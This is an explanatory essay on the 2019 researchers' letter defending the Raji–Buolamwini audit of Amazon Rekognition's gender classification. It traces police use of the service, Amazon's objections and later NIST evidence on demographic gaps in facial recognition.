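# The 2019 researchers' letter defending the audit of Amazon Rekognition

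## Rekognition, its police customers and the first tests, 2016 to 2018

On 3 April 2019, 26 artificial intelligence researchers published an open letter on Medium titled "On Recent Research Auditing Commercial Facial Analysis Technology". They included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The letter defended an audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which had found that Rekognition, Amazon's cloud service for analysing images and video, often got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong. Amazon had publicly called their work misleading. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Tech By Turing Award Winner* (2019) reported that the researchers also called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police departments. In a passage that BloombergQuint's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* quoted, they argued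 that the laws to protect civil liberties, which Amazon said it supported, did not yet exist.

The argument over Rekognition and the police was almost a year old when the letter appeared. Amazon did not pause police use of its facial recognition until June 2020.

### What Rekognition does

Amazon announced Rekognition in November 2016 at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference, and added a version for video a year later (Amazon Web Services, *Welcoming Amazon Rekognition Video*, 2017). A customer's program sends a picture to Amazon's computers and gets back a description of its contents. The customer needs no special hardware or knowledge of machine learning, and almost anyone can open an account.

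Rekognition offers both facial analysis and facial recognition. Facial analysis predicts attributes of a face, such as a smile, glasses or gender, without identifying the person. A picture agency might use it to find every photograph of a smiling woman in its archive. Facial recognition compares faces, either to confirm that two images show the same person or to search a database for a match. A detective might use it to search a county's mugshots for a face caught on a shop camera. Gender classification, the labelling of a face as male or female, is part of facial analysis. Amazon later relied heavily on this distinction in its reply to the audit, Amazon Web Services' *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. The company wrote that the two features differ completely in their underlying technology and training data.

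Each result of either kind comes with a confidence score, a percentage that is higher when the software's calculation favours the answer more strongly. The score is not a measure of how often the software is right. The customer picks a confidence threshold and discards every answer that scores below it.

Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off, that a detective runs ten photographs against a mugshot database and the software returns one candidate for each. Five candidates score 99% or more, and all five are the right person. Three score between 90% and 99%, and two of those are right. The last two score between 80% and 90%, and both are wrong.

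| Threshold | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Searches left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 99% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 80% to 99% removes every mistake, but it also removes two correct identifications and leaves half the searches with no result. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. In Amazon's own example, someone searching a photo catalogue for sunglasses will happily accept a few bad results, but a wrong match in a criminal investigation can send deputies to the wrong house.

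### Washington County and Orlando

The first known police customer was the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, outside Portland. Chris Adzima, a systems analyst there, uploaded 300,000 mugshots to Amazon's cloud within days of the launch, according to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017). One early search used self-checkout footage of a man who had pretended to scan his goods at a hardware store and then left with them. The search returned a name, and a deputy found a Facebook picture of the named man wearing the same hoodie.

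The county paid about $700 to upload its first photographs to Rekognition and then about $7 a month, according to *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald based partly on two days with the deputies in March 2019. The deputies used Rekognition mostly for ordinary crime, including the theft of an $11.99 tank of welding gas, but office rules also let them identify bodies, unconscious people and suspects who would not give a name. They could also run an artist's sketch through it.

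It is less clear how often the Washington County deputies used Rekognition. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reported that they used it up to 20 times a day, based on emails that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had obtained. The deputies' own log for 2018 recorded somewhat more than 1,000 searches, or about three a day, so 20 was probably a peak. The results of the searches are even harder to establish, because deputies did not have to mention them in their reports. Officials spoke of dozens of arrests, but a records request turned up only nine reports that mentioned a face search.

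The county's handling of confidence scores is relevant to Amazon's later statements. An article by Route Fifty (2017) gave the minimum similarity for a match as 80%, but a later Route Fifty article that year described a system that returned up to five candidates with a similarity above 50%. By the time the Post's reporters visited, Adzima had removed the scores deputies saw and set the system to return five faces for every search, however poor the match, because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had broken something. In February 2018 the office told the ACLU's Oregon branch that it had no policy on facial recognition, in a reply reproduced with ACLU of Oregon's *Public records request related to the Amazon Rekognition facial recognition service* (2018). It later adopted a four-page policy that required a link to a crime and prohibited mass surveillance, with some exceptions.

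Orlando, Florida, wanted a more ambitious system that would watch live camera feeds and alert officers when a wanted person walked past. The city signed up in December 2017, and the contract, which is among the ACLU of Oregon records, shows that Amazon waived its entire $39,000 consulting fee. In a speech in South Korea the following May, Ranju Das, who ran the Rekognition unit, described Orlando as a city with cameras everywhere, streaming to Amazon for real-time searches. Amazon later corrected him. WLRN's *Orlando Police End Test Of Amazon's Real-Time Facial 'Rekognition' System* (2018) reported that the pilot covered eight video streams and the faces of seven officers who had volunteered.

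That pilot lapsed in June 2018, and a second ran from October 2018 to July 2019. Some cameras hung so high that they captured only the tops of heads, the feeds kept dropping out, and the city's chief information officer told Orlando Weekly, "We've never gotten to the point to test images." The Orlando pilots therefore produced no evidence about Rekognition's accuracy. The FBI began its own trial in early 2018 to sort the huge volumes of video it collects in investigations, according to Biometric Update's *FBI trialing Amazon facial biometrics for video processing*.

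### The protests of 2018

Most people learned of these customers on 22 May 2018, when the ACLU published the records its branches had gathered. The ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* reported that neither Washington County nor Orlando could produce any record of having discussed the service publicly before adopting it. Washington County had also signed a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon, which it then cited as a reason to withhold documents.

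On the same day, a coalition wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking him to take Rekognition "off the table for governments". Human Rights Watch (2018), one of the 41 signatories, published the text. The signatories were concerned about surveillance. They feared that police would use body cameras to identify protesters, that federal agencies would track immigrants, and that heavily policed communities would be harmed most. They said little about error rates, and a more accurate Rekognition would have made most of these harms worse. The researchers who wrote in 2019 reached the same demand through a dispute about measurement.

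In June, 19 shareholders also wrote to Bezos. *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (Gray, 2018) reported that they worried about sales to authoritarian governments. They also worried about the share price, according to the press release accompanying *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (ACLU, 2018). The ACLU delivered the shareholders' letter with more than 150,000 petition signatures.

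Amazon's own employees followed within days. In a letter that Gizmodo printed in full, they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir, a data-mining firm that worked for the immigration authorities. They also asked Amazon to disclose which police agencies used its services, and how. That autumn, an anonymous employee wrote that 450 colleagues had signed, according to Biometric Update's *Orlando police sign on for second trial of Amazon facial recognition technology*.

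Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, had already given the company's answer in Amazon Web Services' *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*. Wood wrote that Amazon's terms prohibited illegal uses, that nobody had reported any abuse by police, and that banning a promising technology because somebody might misuse it would be as wrong as banning computers would have been. The argument against a ban is serious, but the absence of reported abuse is much weaker evidence, since a suspect might never find out that the best-known police customer had run a face search.

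### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), published that February, turned accuracy into a public issue. It tested gender classification by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, but not Amazon. Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had earlier helped build an art installation that tracked people's heads. She noticed that it worked so poorly on darker-skinned users that the team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

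She and Timnit Gebru needed a new set of photographs to measure the problem properly. About 80% and 86% of the people in the two existing test sets they examined had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score a high average. They built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the PPB, compared with 4.4% of one of the older sets.

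Three annotators, including the authors, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin labels. These follow the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The gender labels were based on names, titles such as "Mr" or "Ms", and appearance. Only male and female were used because the companies' products had only those two categories.

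The table gives the share of faces in each group that each product labelled wrongly.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin, two of the products had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

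The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the gap by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in quality and the members varied widely in skin type. The gap remained, with error rates of 23.8% to 36.0% for darker-skinned women and zero to 1.6% for lighter-skinned men. The researchers were cautious about the cause, noting that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that the companies' training data lacked.

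They also examined the confidence scores from IBM's product, the only one of the three to report them. The scores were near the maximum for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 out of 1 for darker-skinned women. A customer who set a strict threshold might therefore remove the errors, but would lose more answers about darker-skinned women than about anyone else, so the service would still be unequal.

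None of this measured facial recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru said others would have to find out whether the gaps carried over to identifying people. Buolamwini told MIT News that both tasks rely on the same data-driven techniques, which is a reason to suspect a similar gap but does not establish one.

### The ACLU's test of Congress

In July 2018 the ACLU of Northern California spent $12.33 to test Amazon's Rekognition. It loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into the software and searched them for the face of every sitting member of Congress, leaving the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software wrongly matched 28 members, about one in 19, to people in the arrest photographs.

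Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Rekognition mismatched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 white members. This difference is suggestive, but it rests on about eleven people and depends on the database as well as the software. If the arrest photographs included a disproportionate number of Black men, a Black congressman would have more potential lookalikes among them, even if the algorithm worked equally well on every face.

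Amazon objected to the 80% threshold. A spokesperson said it was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that the company guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A day later, in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) advised police to use 99%, and to treat a match as only one piece of evidence among several. Amazon had also repeated the test at 99% against 850,000 faces and found no false matches, GeekWire reported. The ACLU replied that the company had moved from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours.

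Amazon was right that a higher threshold removes false matches, and its rerun supported this by returning none from a database 34 times as large. But the rerun searched for people who were not in the database, so any match would have been wrong, and the test could not measure how many correct matches the police would lose at a 99% threshold. Amazon had also chosen the 80% default, and the product did not require police customers to change it. In Washington County, the deputies whom the Post's reporters met the following spring were still getting five faces for every search, with no scores attached.

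## The audit and Amazon's objections, August 2018 to February 2019

In mid-2018 there were no public figures on how well Rekognition classified gender. Gender Shades had not covered Amazon, and the ACLU's test of Congress had measured facial recognition, not gender classification. On 21 August 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a University of Toronto student interning at the MIT Media Lab that summer, ran the PPB photographs through Rekognition and four competing products. They published the results on 24 January 2019, and Amazon attacked the findings within two days.

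### Does naming companies work?

Amazon's score was a side result of *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which mainly examined whether companies fix a biased product after somebody publicly names them.

They used Gender Shades as a case study. Gender Shades had borrowed a procedure from computer security, where a researcher who finds a security flaw in a product tells the company privately, gives it time to respond and then publishes. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ received the results on 19 December 2017, in a version that left out the companies' names. The names became public in February 2018. The paper named several competitors together so that a company that saw a rival fix its product would feel pressure to do the same.

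If publicly naming companies leads them to improve, the three named companies should have improved by August 2018. For comparison, Raji and Buolamwini added two companies that had not been named. They chose Amazon because its sales to police had come to light that year. They chose Kairos, a Florida startup, because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades. This also makes Kairos an imperfect comparison, since it already knew about the problem and had said that it cared.

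### How the test worked

The researchers used the interface that each company sells to software developers. Like any customer, they could submit a picture and see the label that came back, but they had no access to the model or its training data. Their external audit tested the output that developers would use in their own products, where any errors would carry over.

No company received the PPB between the two audits, but Gender Shades described the photographs in enough detail for a company to collect them itself. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that a product could have improved more on official portraits of these parliamentarians than on other faces.

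Their measure was subgroup error, the share of processed faces in one group that the product labels wrongly. Let S be the faces in a group for which the product returned a label, g(x) the product's label for face x, and c(x) the label in the benchmark. Then:

err(S) = (number of faces x in S with g(x) ≠ c(x)) ÷ (number of faces in S)

A face that the software fails to detect is left out of S, so it counts neither as a success nor as an error. This can make a product look more accurate. Suppose the software is shown 100 women, detects 80 faces and gets 20 of those wrong. Its subgroup error is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If the 20 undetected faces also counted as errors, the figure would be 40%.

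The researchers treated whichever label had the higher confidence score, male or female, as the product's answer. They discarded no answers for low confidence, so an answer of "female" that barely beat "male" counted the same as one with near-total confidence.

This choice can greatly change the measured error rate. IBM ran its own version of Gender Shades on its updated product and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only answers with confidence above 99%. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cited IBM's lower figure in criticising Raji and Buolamwini's study and its press coverage.

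### What the audit found

The table gives the share of processed faces that each product mislabelled in August 2018, with the 2017 figure for darker-skinned women where available.

| Product | Everyone | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 0.0% | 31.37% | Not tested |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 0.0% | 22.50% | Not tested |
| IBM | 4.4% | 0.3% | 16.97% | 34.7% |
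| Face++ | 1.6% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 34.5% |
| Microsoft | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 20.8% |

Amazon's error rates for the two remaining groups were about 7% for lighter-skinned women and 1% for darker-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru's published breakdown of the PPB allows these percentages to be converted into approximate numbers of faces. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the 1,270 parliamentarians, or about 271 faces. Rekognition labelled about 85 of them as men, while Microsoft's product got only about four of them wrong. Rekognition made no mistakes on the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men. It mislabelled about 110 faces across the whole benchmark, so darker-skinned women account for more than three quarters of its errors.

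A gap of 85 errors to none is far too large to be due to chance in which parliamentarians were included. Microsoft's result also rules out the explanation that the photographs of these women were too poor for any software to classify.

The evidence on the study's main question is encouraging but thinner. All three named companies released new versions after receiving the results, IBM in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, for whom it had been lowest, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But IBM also said it had already been working on the problem for months. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos, the unnamed companies, in 2017, so there is no way to tell whether they had improved more slowly or started further behind. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged this limitation.

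Kairos complicates the comparison further. Its chief executive, Melissa Doval, said that Buolamwini's work had inspired a more accurate version of its software, released in October 2018, according to *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, a New York Times report republished by the Australian broadcaster SBS. The release came two months too late for the audit, but it suggests that the publicity also influenced a company Gender Shades had never named.

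Buolamwini told the Times that she had sent Amazon preliminary results about seven months before publication, which would be around June 2018, and had heard nothing back. When she and Raji tested Rekognition again in August, it had not improved. She had also emailed Jeff Bezos directly that summer, according to the Associated Press report *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019). She told the agency she was surprised to find Amazon only as far along as its rivals had been the year before.

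### Wood's reply

Matt Wood, who had answered the ACLU the previous summer, responded to the audit in a post for Amazon Web Services, calling the paper and its press coverage misleading. Wood wrote that a single accuracy score is of little use in judging a machine learning system, though people tend to treat it like a mark on a maths exam. Interpreting the score also requires knowing what the system was predicting, how confident it was and what the customer wanted the answer for. Amazon argued that the researchers had made mistakes on all three.

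The objection that got the most attention was that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Wood quoted a phrase about exposing "performance vulnerabilities in commercial facial recognition products", which in the paper describes the aim of Gender Shades, and pointed out that the tests had used facial analysis. Wood argued that facial analysis has no information about what makes one face different from another, so a detective could not use it to identify a suspect. On this view, labelling a woman as a man is a fault in a photo-sorting tool and is not evidence of whether a police search would match her to somebody else's mugshot. In a statement to the Times, Wood said that results from facial analysis could not support a conclusion about the accuracy of facial recognition for any use, including policing.

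Wood also complained that the paper did not give a confidence threshold. Amazon did not know which one the researchers had used, and Wood wrote that the results were "much different" at the threshold the company recommended. The only threshold recommended in the post was 99%, for police who use facial recognition to identify someone in an investigation, and Wood gave none for gender classification. In a fuller statement to the technology site VentureBeat, Wood added that the paper did not represent how a customer would use Rekognition.

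The version of the software was also in dispute. In November 2018, three months after the audit and two months before its publication, Amazon made what Wood called a significant set of improvements, so the published results described a version it had since replaced. Wood rejected any suggestion that Amazon had not been improving Rekognition, and said the software was on its fourth significant update.

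To support these objections, Amazon Web Services reported two tests of its own. One repeated the gender classification task on the latest version of Rekognition with more than 12,000 photographs, nearly ten times as many as the PPB contains. The set had 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six groups: South Asian, Hispanic, East Asian, Caucasian, African American and Middle Eastern. Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. With 1,000 women in each group, a gap like the one in the audit would have been obvious. However, Amazon grouped people by ethnicity, whereas the PPB groups them by skin type. Wood did not publish the error rates or the photographs, or say where the photographs came from.

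The other test used facial recognition, which Wood considered the proper way to test police use. Amazon took portraits from parliamentary websites, similar to those in the PPB, and searched for them in MegaFace, a research collection of a million images. At a 99% threshold, Rekognition returned no false matches. As with Amazon's earlier rerun of the ACLU test, Wood did not report how many correct matches the police would lose at that setting.

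Wood wrote that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the audit's results, and that the researchers had not acknowledged or accepted its direct offers to discuss them and collaborate. Buolamwini had made a similar complaint about Amazon. Both complaints could be true if Amazon made its offers only after the study was finished, but Wood gave no dates.

Amazon had not taken part in the standard tests of facial recognition software run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Wood said that NIST could not download Rekognition because it runs as a large system of several models, databases and search tools in Amazon's data centres, and that testing one component alone would not show how it works for customers. Wood added that Amazon would welcome working with NIST on a suitable test. Amazon revised this passage on 1 February, saying that the post now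 accurately reflected the state of testing with the agency.

At the end of the post, Wood put the word "tests" in quotation marks and accused the researchers of amplifying "false and misleading conclusions through the news media".

### Punke's guidelines

Two weeks after the audit came out, Amazon turned from the study to legislation. In February 2019, Michael Punke, vice president for global public policy at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. Microsoft had already asked Congress to regulate facial recognition, and Amazon said it too supported a national law.

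Punke began with the outside tests and made broader claims than Wood had. He wrote that in every case Amazon had shown that the testers had not used the service properly. He also wrote that when Amazon repeated the tests correctly, facial recognition was more accurate and less biased than people doing the same work by hand, but he gave no figures for that comparison. He also accused the testers of refusing to publish their "training data and testing parameters", by which he presumably meant the test photographs and settings, since an audit does not train anything.

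Like Wood, Punke said that Amazon had received no reports of police misusing Rekognition in more than two years. Amazon was relying on others to report misuse. In December 2018 it had told Jimmy Gomez, a congressman investigating its sales, that it did not audit its customers for privacy reasons.

The post then proposed five guidelines for legislators:

1. Users of facial recognition must obey the law, including civil rights law. Punke wanted no ambiguity about whether the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government, could restrict its use.
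2. Police must have a person review each match before they decide to question or detain anyone, and must not act on a match alone. Unlocking a phone or an office door would need no such review.
3. Amazon recommends a 99% confidence threshold when police use the technology to identify people, or when its use could threaten civil liberties.
4. Police should publish regular reports on whether and how they use facial recognition, and on the safeguards they have in place.
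5. Shops, restaurants and other public or commercial premises should put up a written notice where they combine it with video surveillance.

These guidelines would have placed far more demands on the police than on Amazon. AWS made its customers responsible for lawful use, and none of the five would have required a company to measure subgroup error before selling a product. In a separate passage, Punke supported independent standards and testing and offered NIST Amazon's help. But he opposed any ban, on the same grounds Wood had given in 2018: "New technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse."

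### Buolamwini's first replies

Buolamwini answered Wood in a long Medium post, which Biometric Update summarised in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She began by arguing that even perfectly accurate facial recognition could be used for mass surveillance or to help a government single out a minority.

She then addressed Wood's distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition. She argued that any system that processes faces needs checking for bias, and that the two kinds are related because both must first detect a face. Software had often failed to detect the faces of people of colour, and studies that counted only detected faces, including her own audit, missed these failures. She also disputed that gender classification was irrelevant to policing, since police could use it to narrow a search, as NIST had described.

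Buolamwini replied that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that, according to NIST's research, users of facial analysis often keep the default settings. Because customers do not all move to a new version at once, she asked how many had adopted the November update. She said that nobody could judge Amazon's test of 12,000 photographs without knowing more about the people in them.

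During the dispute, a spokesperson for the Washington County sheriff's office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it used Rekognition only to generate leads and that officers made the final decisions. An Amazon spokesperson responded by praising the county as a good example of how the technology could help police.

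## What the letter argued and how its arguments hold up, April 2019

The letter answered Wood's and Punke's posts largely point by point. Its wording here comes from the news reports that quoted it.

### Who signed

Twenty-six people had signed the letter when it reached the press, and more signed later. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* counted about 45 names, and Hamilton (2019) reported 55 in Business Insider on 4 April. Computerworld dated the posting to late March, as did Buolamwini (2019) in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a House committee that May. So the letter may have been on Medium for some days before the signatories publicised it.

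Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, was the best-known signatory. Anima Anandkumar had been a principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division before moving to Caltech and the chip maker Nvidia. Timnit Gebru, by then at Google, had co-written Gender Shades and was defending a method she had helped design. According to the New York Times story reposted by Low (2019) in *Why AI Experts From Google, Facebook, Microsoft Urge Amazon To Stop Selling*, her Google colleagues Margaret Mitchell and Andrea Frome also signed, as did Georgia Gkioxari of Facebook and William Isaac of DeepMind. Other signatories worked at Microsoft, Intel, OpenAI, Harvard and Berkeley. Some of these employers competed with Amazon, and Microsoft sold facial recognition itself, but most of the letter's arguments rest on facts outsiders can check.

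The signatories' reasons varied. Anandkumar said the letter's technical character had persuaded her, according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*. She wanted scientists to work out how to measure these systems before legislators wrote the rules, and she did not want the rules to hold back research. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder, was more worried about misuse. He told Quartz that customers could use a cloud service maliciously without the supplier knowing, and that a company as influential as Amazon helped set norms for everyone else. Bengio told Bloomberg that he hoped for government regulation, so that companies that behaved well would not lose out to those that did not.

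### Is bias in facial analysis a warning about facial recognition?

Wood had objected that the audit tested the wrong feature. The signatories replied that many machine learning researchers see facial analysis and facial recognition as closely related, and that developers can use facial recognition datasets to train facial analysis models, VentureBeat reported. How direct the relationship is depends on how a company builds its products. The signatories drew the fairly modest conclusion that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", particularly in police work.

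ITIF had already made the opposing case more bluntly than Amazon. It accepted that some facial analysis products did worse on darker and female faces, but compared facial analysis and facial recognition to apple trees and apple sauce. It accused newspapers of turning a finding about gender labels into one about police searches, and added that police do not use software to determine the gender of people they encounter. This view of police work is too narrow, because officers can also use facial analysis to search video. Buolamwini told Congress of a report by The Intercept that IBM had equipped New York police to search footage by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair, though this example did not involve Amazon.

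*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, published eight months later by three NIST scientists (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), gives the clearest technical account of how gender classification differs from facial recognition. A gender classifier takes one picture and picks a category that its developers built in. A facial recognition program, which has no built-in information about any particular person, finds the face in a picture, converts it into a list of numbers related to the person's identity, and compares that list with the one from another picture to produce a similarity score.

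Grother and colleagues wrote that classification and recognition work differently, which supports Wood. They also complained that people had widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against facial recognition, which neither study had tested. They agreed with the signatories on vocabulary, treating recognition as one branch of face analysis. Despite working differently, a company's gender classifier and its recognition program may both learn too little about darker-skinned women's faces if the company has few pictures of them.

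Some evidence about recognition itself already existed when the letter appeared. Buolamwini cited a government-backed February 2019 study of 11 commercial facial recognition systems, in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor the researchers examined. The systems were slower and less accurate on darker-skinned people.

The NIST study was far larger. It ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs were mugshots, visa and immigration photographs, and pictures from border crossings. Grother and colleagues counted false positives, which are matches between pictures of two different people, and false negatives, which are failures to match two pictures of the same person.

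When the algorithms compared pairs of pictures, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negatives varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three, and in the mugshots they were lowest for Black people.

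Searching a database is closer to what detectives do. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that NIST tested such searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for African American women. But a few developers supplied search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

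A trade body, the Security Industry Association, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, replied that large ratios can hide small numbers. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, which must therefore have been 0.01%. Both look tiny, but a database search gives the software many chances to go wrong. If it treats a search as n separate comparisons, each with a false match rate of p, then:

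chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the software compares a Black woman's photo with mugshots of 1,000 other Black women, and each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. For a white man compared with 1,000 other white men at 0.01%, it is about 10%. Police who search large databases can set a stricter threshold, which lowers both figures but does not necessarily close the gap.

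More recent tests show the same pattern in better software. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, analysed NIST's results from March 2025. Among the ten best performers, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men. Only some companies had greatly reduced their gaps over the years. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that in practice the company saw only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups.

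*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (December 2025), NIST's latest explanation of its database tests, gives the example of an algorithm that falsely matched West African women about 19 times as often as Eastern European women, and East Asian women about 200 times as often. Another algorithm's false match rate for every group was within three times its rate for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match and may explain part of the gap between those two groups.

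These results support the signatories' claim as they worded it. Large demographic gaps are common in facial recognition, so a gap in a company's facial analysis is a good reason to test its recognition product too. But the results do not show that Rekognition's recognition feature was biased. The summary of the 2019 study includes no result for an Amazon algorithm, and Wood had said in January of that year that NIST could not download Rekognition to test it. NIST also did not examine whether companies with poor gender classifiers tend to have poor recognition programs, so the study gives no basis for inferring one from the other.

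### Testing Rekognition the way customers use it

Both Amazon executives had complained that the testers misused the service, and Wood had objected that the audit gave no confidence threshold. The signatories answered, in a passage quoted by Make Tech Easier, that Rekognition needed testing "in ways that it is likely to be used". Those ways include use by customers who never see the model, its training data or its settings. The signatories also pointed out that the Washington County sheriff's office had admitted not following Amazon's recommended threshold.

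Amazon's objection was stronger than Wood had made it. ITIF quoted Amazon's documentation for facial analysis, which recommended a threshold of at least 99% whenever a wrong classification could harm the person in the picture. That recommendation covered sensitive uses of gender labels, and the audit had not followed it.

IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.46% when the company counted only results above 99% confidence and 16.97% in the audit, which shows how much the testing method can affect the result.

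One product could produce both figures. The PPB includes roughly 271 darker-skinned women, and at the audit's error rate IBM's product gets 46 of them wrong. If a 99% threshold left 200 answers, seven of them wrong, the error rate would fall to 3.5%, but the product would no longer give an answer for 71 women, 32 of whom it had labelled correctly. The number of discarded answers is invented. IBM also used its own photographs, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. A fair comparison would need the error rate at each threshold and the share of each group left without an answer.

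The audit's figure better reflects the results for a customer who accepts whichever label the software scores higher, while IBM's better reflects the results for one who follows advice to use a strict threshold. Washington County's admission shows that a police customer could ignore such advice, but it concerned facial recognition, so it does not show that police would use gender labels without a threshold.

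The county's practice of returning five faces for every search also complicates the argument about bias. Grother and colleagues treat such searches as a special case because anyone missing from the database gets a full list of wrong candidates, whatever their race or sex. Differences between groups in the software's false positive rate then don't matter, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews the list. Amazon's assurances about a 99% threshold and part of the evidence that critics would later draw from NIST were therefore both irrelevant to these searches.

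### Could Amazon have checked the results?

Punke had accused outside testers of refusing to share their data and settings, and Wood had said that Amazon could not reproduce the audit. The signatories replied that the data was available under licence through the Gender Shades website. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that they also said IBM and Microsoft, which could not license the data, had followed the paper's guidelines and produced comparable results.

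This answer is mostly convincing, though it also partly supports Punke. If the terms excluded IBM and Microsoft, they may well have excluded Amazon too, and a company accused of bias has a fair claim to see the images the accusation was based on. "Comparable" is also a generous description in IBM's case, given the difference between its own figure and the audit's.

But Amazon could have collected the portraits itself, as it had collected similar ones for its own test of facial recognition. It could then have run gender classification on them, sorted them by skin type and published the errors with and without a threshold. That would have been a much closer check than the one Wood reported, which used a different set of 12,000 photographs.

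### Ethnicity and skin type

Wood had said that those 12,000 photographs showed no significant difference in accuracy between six ethnic groups. The signatories objected that ethnicity is a social category, whereas the audit had sorted people by skin type. They called it "disconcerting" that Wood had failed to recognise the distinction while discrediting peer-reviewed work.

The researchers were right that the two tests measured different things. People of one ethnicity can have very different skin tones, so an average for African American women could hide a higher error rate among those with the darkest skin.

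But it probably could not hide a gap as large as the audit's. Amazon's set included 1,000 African American women. If only half of them had skin in the audit's darker range, and Rekognition got 31% of that half wrong, it would have made about 155 mistakes on them alone, which Amazon would hardly have missed. Something else must explain most of the difference between the two tests, such as the November 2018 update, easier photographs or a confidence threshold. Amazon did not publish enough detail to tell which.

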